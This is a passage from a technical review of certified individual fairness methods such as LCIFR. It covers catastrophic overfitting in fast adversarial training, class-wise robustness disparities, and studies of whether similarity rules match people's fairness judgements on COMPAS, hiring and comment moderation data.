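One-step training can fail much more abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that FGSM can train robust networks with little computation if each search starts from a random point in the box. They also identified the failure now called catastrophic overfitting. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, accuracy against PGD drops to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy against FGSM rises. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same combination in their network trained on FGSM examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic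 Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger hidden in its input.

Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights, the network's accuracy against PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

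Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to return the network to the robust weights.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation data falls more than 8 points below its best value. A stronger one-step method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10 without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with weight averaging, which took about twice as long.

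Four runs are too few to call the problem solved, since by Pan's own calculation they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Other remedies in *SORA*'s survey include larger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on abnormal adversarial examples. Random starts alone are unreliable. In Pan's comparison they gave 43.1% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs.

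LCIFR's data consumer has no reason to take this risk. One FGSM step finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, and multi-step PGD takes little compute on a small network. Any collapse would show up in the certified rate, because the solver's proofs don't depend on an attack.

### Uneven losses across classes

An average drop in accuracy can hide a much larger drop for one class. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu and colleagues showed that adversarial training can create serious disparities between classes in both clean accuracy and robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with the first measurements of this effect, in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes.

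A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A lender accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. Defaulters' scores average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, repayers' scores average +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally common. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.17, which refuses 12.1% of repayers and accepts 4.8% of defaulters.

If the lender instead minimises errors after every score has moved by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the best threshold becomes 0.12. On unperturbed scores, this threshold refuses 18.9% of repayers and accepts 1.3% of defaulters. Overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points, but accuracy on repayers falls by 6.8. Even under the perturbation, the lender refuses 35% of repayers, compared with 25% at the previous threshold. The lender gains robustness on average by moving the threshold away from the defaulters' tightly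 packed scores and into the repayers' more scattered ones.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several later methods that try to even out the losses across classes. Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning adjusts each class's weight in the training loss and its perturbation size according to how accurately the network classifies that class. WAT trains for the class that does worst. DAFA adjusts weights and perturbation sizes to balance robustness between similar classes.

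This loss of accuracy should also occur in a small classifier, since the example needs only one coordinate and two classes. It matters more for a fairness method than for an image classifier, because a decision can be individually fair and still be wrong.

In LCIFR's published results on the Adult census data, balanced accuracy fell about twice as much as plain accuracy under the combined rule. Given the class sizes, the share of high earners the model recognised must have fallen from about 58% to 50%, while its accuracy on everyone else stayed near 91.5%. These figures cover the whole method, so the encoder may have caused most of the fall.

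Differences between demographic groups need to be checked separately. Rivas and Frank added a limit on the gap between the average predicted probabilities for men and women during adversarial training. For logistic regression, the gap between how often the classifier predicted a high income for men and for women fell from 18.5 to 9.1 points, and balanced accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.1%. Most of the improvement came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. The share of high earners the classifier recognised fell by 15.8 points among men and rose by 4.5 points among women. On average over three runs, it recognised high-earning women slightly more often than high-earning men, although the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

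## Whether the similarity rule matches what people consider fair

A certificate proves that a model follows the regulator's similarity rule for one person. If the rule treats the wrong people as similar, the proof is still valid but has little to do with fairness.

### How much the rule decides

The noise rule's tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations equals about 3.95 years of age in the Adult data and about 0.13 grade points for law students. Ruoss and colleagues use 0.3 for every dataset and don't explain why it is the right figure.

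The category rule and the quantile rule also match different people. For law students, the category rule matches people with the same record whatever their race, while the quantile rule matches them by rank within their own racial group, to counter the subordination of one group to another. Suppose the median grade is 3.2 in one group and 3.4 in the other (invented numbers). A classifier that passes everyone above 3.3 obeys the category rule but breaks the quantile rule, because it passes only one of the two median students.

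Ruoss and colleagues don't say whether they scaled the ranks to the size of each group before applying the quantile rule's limit of 24. Without scaling, a student ranked 500th of 1,000 would count as similar to one ranked 500th of 10,000, though the first is average and the second is in the top 5%.

The choice of rule greatly changes how fair a model appears. These are the certified rates on the Law School data:

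| Similarity rule | Ordinary training | LCIFR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 57.9% | 69.2% |
| Category | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Combined | 11.6% | 28.9% |
| Conditional | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| Quantile | 56.5% | 76.9% |

The ordinary models were all between 84.2% and 84.4% accurate, but the certified rate was five times as high under the most lenient rule as under the strictest.

Some of the published tolerances look like misprints. The conditional rule allows law students with grades below 3.4 to differ by 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.1694 points. Above 3.4 it allows 0.2 standard deviations, which should be 0.0847 points, but the paper gives 0.847. The age tolerances for German borrowers, 0.24 and 0.47 years, imply that borrowers' ages have a standard deviation of only 1.2 years. All three values seem to be off by a factor of ten. These errors don't necessarily affect the results, because the rules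 set tolerances in standard deviations.

### What people say when asked

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), participants' own definitions of fairness overwhelmingly matched the principle of individual fairness. The study does not settle what makes two job seekers similar, and it warns that comparing people by their qualifications may itself be unfair.

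In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to infer a similarity rule from judgements about defendants. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and did not rush. Each participant rated how likely 200 real defendants were to commit another crime, on a five-point scale, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers assumed that defendants with the same risk rating were similar, rather than asking participants to rate similarity, and fitted weighted distances between defendants to the risk ratings.

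On held-out defendants, the fitted distances reproduced the order of the ratings better than plain Euclidean distance. When Wang and colleagues fitted distances to the COMPAS tool's own scores instead, the share of comparisons in the wrong order fell by at most 5 percentage points. They reported this as an improvement "by a large margin", though the results varied about as much between random splits of the data.

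The assumption behind the method is also doubtful. If participants rate one group as riskier out of prejudice, the fitted distance will count membership of that group as a real difference. Participants disagreed, too, about how to act on a rating. Of the defendants each considered extremely likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators directly judge the similarity of defendants in 500 African-American pairs and 500 Caucasian pairs, without seeing their race. Agreement was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents whether a given difference in risk scores was acceptable for two similar defendants. Black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and white respondents 50%. The typical Black respondent was as likely as not to accept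 a gap of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. With panels this small, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 participants whether it was fair for a model to label one defendant low-risk and another high-risk when their criminal histories were nearly the same. They used 14 such pairs of Maryland defendants. In one pair, both had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. One group of participants saw only the criminal histories, and the others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

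If the rule had matched people's views, most answers should have been "unfair". Instead, 54% of answers were "fair" among participants who saw only criminal histories, and 54% to 58% were "fair" in the other groups. The differences were not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues focus on the comparison between groups, but the 54% is at least as important. Many participants may have thought that even a close match on criminal history was not close enough, or they may have trusted the model's labels.

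The optional comments differed more by attribute. Of 66 comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to justify the different labels, often arguing that a younger person has more years left to commit crimes. Of 13 that mentioned race, 11 called the difference unfair and said race should not matter or gave it no weight. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity rule for defendants should take age and sex into account but ignore race, as LCIFR's category rule for COMPAS does. Since the ratings did not differ between race and sex, this conclusion rests mainly on their legal and policy arguments.

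People agreed more about online comments. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) took comments that mentioned a demographic group and changed the group by swapping words, using a text-rewriting network, or prompting the language model GPT-3. They showed each of 720 pairs to nine crowdworkers, who lived in the US and had passed a qualification test. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Depending on the rewriting method, 83% to 86% of answers were "unfair", and "unfair" was the majority answer for 94% to 98% of pairs. In a second sample of 500 pairs, which covered more groups, workers predicted what the average American would say. "Unfair" made up 71% of these answers and was the majority answer for 79% of pairs.

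The workers could also answer that deleting the first comment would require deleting the second, but not the reverse. For example, "I don't like this movie. It is so old" is harmless, while the same comment with "gay" in place of "old" is an insult. LCIFR's rules can't express this one-way relation, because they require the same decision for both members of a similar pair.

### Training on people's judgements

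Dorner and colleagues trained a network on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict which pairs deserve equal treatment. They used it to filter a pool of about 100,000 pairs, then trained a classifier of toxic comments with a penalty for scoring the two comments in a pair differently. The last column gives the share of human-approved pairs that received the same decision:

| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Treated alike |
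|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Swaps of 50 identity words | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Swaps from a longer word list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| Full pool | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Full pool, filtered | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Full pool plus 10,000 false pairs | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Same, filtered | 79.3% | 98.7% |

Swapping words from a list achieved most of the improvement without any human judgements. Filtering the full pool added 0.9 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. Most pairs in the pool were already valid, and the filter caught only about 29% of the pairs that people rejected.

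Shah trained models to predict reoffending using the survey's tolerances, although the features differed somewhat from those the annotators saw. With one training method, using the survey's tolerances instead of 0.10 for everyone reduced the violation rate from 22.1% to 3.4% and accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%.

A model can also meet a tolerance without becoming any fairer. Shah cut every score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of what it was, so a risk of 90% became 54%. Violations fell to zero, but every decision at the 0.5 threshold stayed the same, so similar people on opposite sides of it still got opposite decisions. The scores also became less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that results from giving everybody a score of 50%. Shrinking the scores this way would not help under LCIFR, which compares decisions.

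Standards can also change after training. In Shah's example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the old standard allows a gap of 1/3 between each person and the next. A new standard allows only 1/6 between the first two and between the last two. Moving each score by 1/12 is enough to meet it, but this widens the middle gap to 1/2 and breaks the old standard. To meet both, some scores must move by 1/6. Shah proves that with *n* people, keeping the old standard can multiply the necessary change by up to *n*/2.

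### Deriving the rule from the model

Because it may be easier to judge a similarity rule than to write one, Yeom and Fredrikson start from a finished model and derive a distance between people under which the model is individually fair. A model that is fair under one distance is also fair under any larger one, so they look for a minimal metric, a distance that cannot shrink without making the model unfair.

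If any distance is allowed, the minimal one is simply the difference between the model's outputs for two people, which explains nothing. Yeom and Fredrikson restrict the search to distances that give each feature a fixed weight. For a linear model, the minimal metric then adds up the differences in each feature, weighted by the absolute values of the model's own weights. For the bank's score in the first section, it is

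d = 1.2 × |income gap| + 0.9 × |debt gap| + 0.5 × |years gap| + 0.7 × |group gap|

Two people's scores never differ by more than d, and they differ by exactly d when every difference between them moves the score in the same direction. No weight can be smaller without breaking this limit. If the weight for group were 0.6, two people who differed only in group would be at distance 0.6 but have scores 0.7 apart. A regulator can see from the formula that racial group matters as much to this bank as 0.58 standard deviations of income, and can reject the model.

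Neural networks have no such simple formula. Yeom and Fredrikson instead choose a distance, with weights taken from a logistic regression trained on the same data, and use randomised smoothing to make the network's probabilities fair under it. In a test on detecting epileptic seizures, the network was 96.6% accurate and the logistic regression 82.2%. Smoothing with Gaussian noise lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three distances they tried. However, the guarantee no longer holds once a threshold turns the probabilities into decisions. For decisions about people, taking the weights from a model trained on past outcomes could also build past discrimination into the definition of similarity.

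### Audits by nearest neighbours

Auditors without an agreed rule often compare each person with the people in the dataset whose records are closest. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) examined how much small errors in the data affect the results. The audit scored each person from 0 to 1 on how well the model's prediction for them agreed with its predictions for their ten nearest neighbours. Maity then moved everyone's data by a random amount of up to 0.2 and kept the predictions fixed.

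On COMPAS, only 51.5% of people kept the same ten neighbours, compared with 76.5% on Adult and 70.5% on a bank marketing dataset. But the audit scores changed by an average of only 0.004 on COMPAS, and by less on the other two. About one neighbour in ten changed on COMPAS, and the model usually made nearly the same prediction for the old and new neighbours.

Maity also proves that a person's neighbours stay the same if the nearest outsider is further away than the furthest neighbour by more than four times the largest distance any person's point moves. Both points in a pair can move, so the distance between them can change by at most twice that amount. In the worst case, the neighbour's distance grows by this maximum and the outsider's shrinks by the same amount.

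Audits that reported only the worst neighbour were less stable than those that used a trimmed mean or median. LCIFR is similarly strict, but its result doesn't depend on who else is in the dataset. Even a stable audit may compare the wrong people, because nearest neighbours are people with similar records, and the weight of each feature depends on how the auditor scaled the data.

### Treating everyone equally badly

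A bank that charges every borrower 40% interest is individually fair under any similarity rule. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that their method assumes all parties act reasonably and that the regulator has to consider the ethics and future consequences of the rule. They add that even a diligent regulator may unconsciously build biases into it.

Accuracy offers some protection against treating everyone equally badly, because a classifier that refuses every loan applicant makes an error for each one who would have repaid. But the training data record only whether people repaid, so measuring accuracy can't show that the interest rate was too high. A regulator needs separate standards for how well people should be treated.

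A rule that compares people only within their own group can also miss unequal treatment between groups. Shah points out that under such a rule, a model may give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a 1. LCIFR's noise rule has this gap because it holds categories fixed. A classifier that labelled every Black defendant high-risk and every white defendant low-risk would satisfy the rule for everybody. The category rule for COMPAS closes the gap by ignoring race.

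### Rules that are too broad

A rule can also treat too many people as similar. Tramèr and colleagues raised a version of this objection, known as excessive invariance, to robust image classifiers in 2020. If a box is large enough to contain images that a person would label differently, a classifier that gives the whole box one label must get some of them wrong.

LCIFR's tolerance of 0.3 can have the same effect. In the loan example, the applicant's score is 0.52. If income, debt and years in the job can each vary by 0.3, the scores of similar people in her racial group range from −0.26 to 1.30, or repayment probabilities of 44% to 79%. To be fair to her under this rule, the bank must ignore that difference in repayment probability.

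In Dorner and colleagues' experiment, each false pair matched a random toxic comment with a random harmless one. There were only a tenth as many false pairs as pairs in the original pool, but they lowered balanced accuracy from 85.9% to 71.1%. The result varied widely across the five runs, with a margin of error of 17 points. Stricter filtering with the network trained on human judgements recovered about half of the loss.

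If LCIFR's training radius δ is too large, the producer and consumer can agree on a smaller one without weakening the certificates. If the similarity rule itself is too broad, the regulator has to narrow it, for example by setting a separate tolerance for each feature. Neither problem shows up in the certified rate. LCIFR's model of German credit risk had a high certified rate even though its predictions were nearly random. In Dorner and colleagues' experiment, adding the false pairs also slightly raised the share of valid pairs treated alike, from 96.5% to 97.8%, so only the drop in accuracy indicated a problem.
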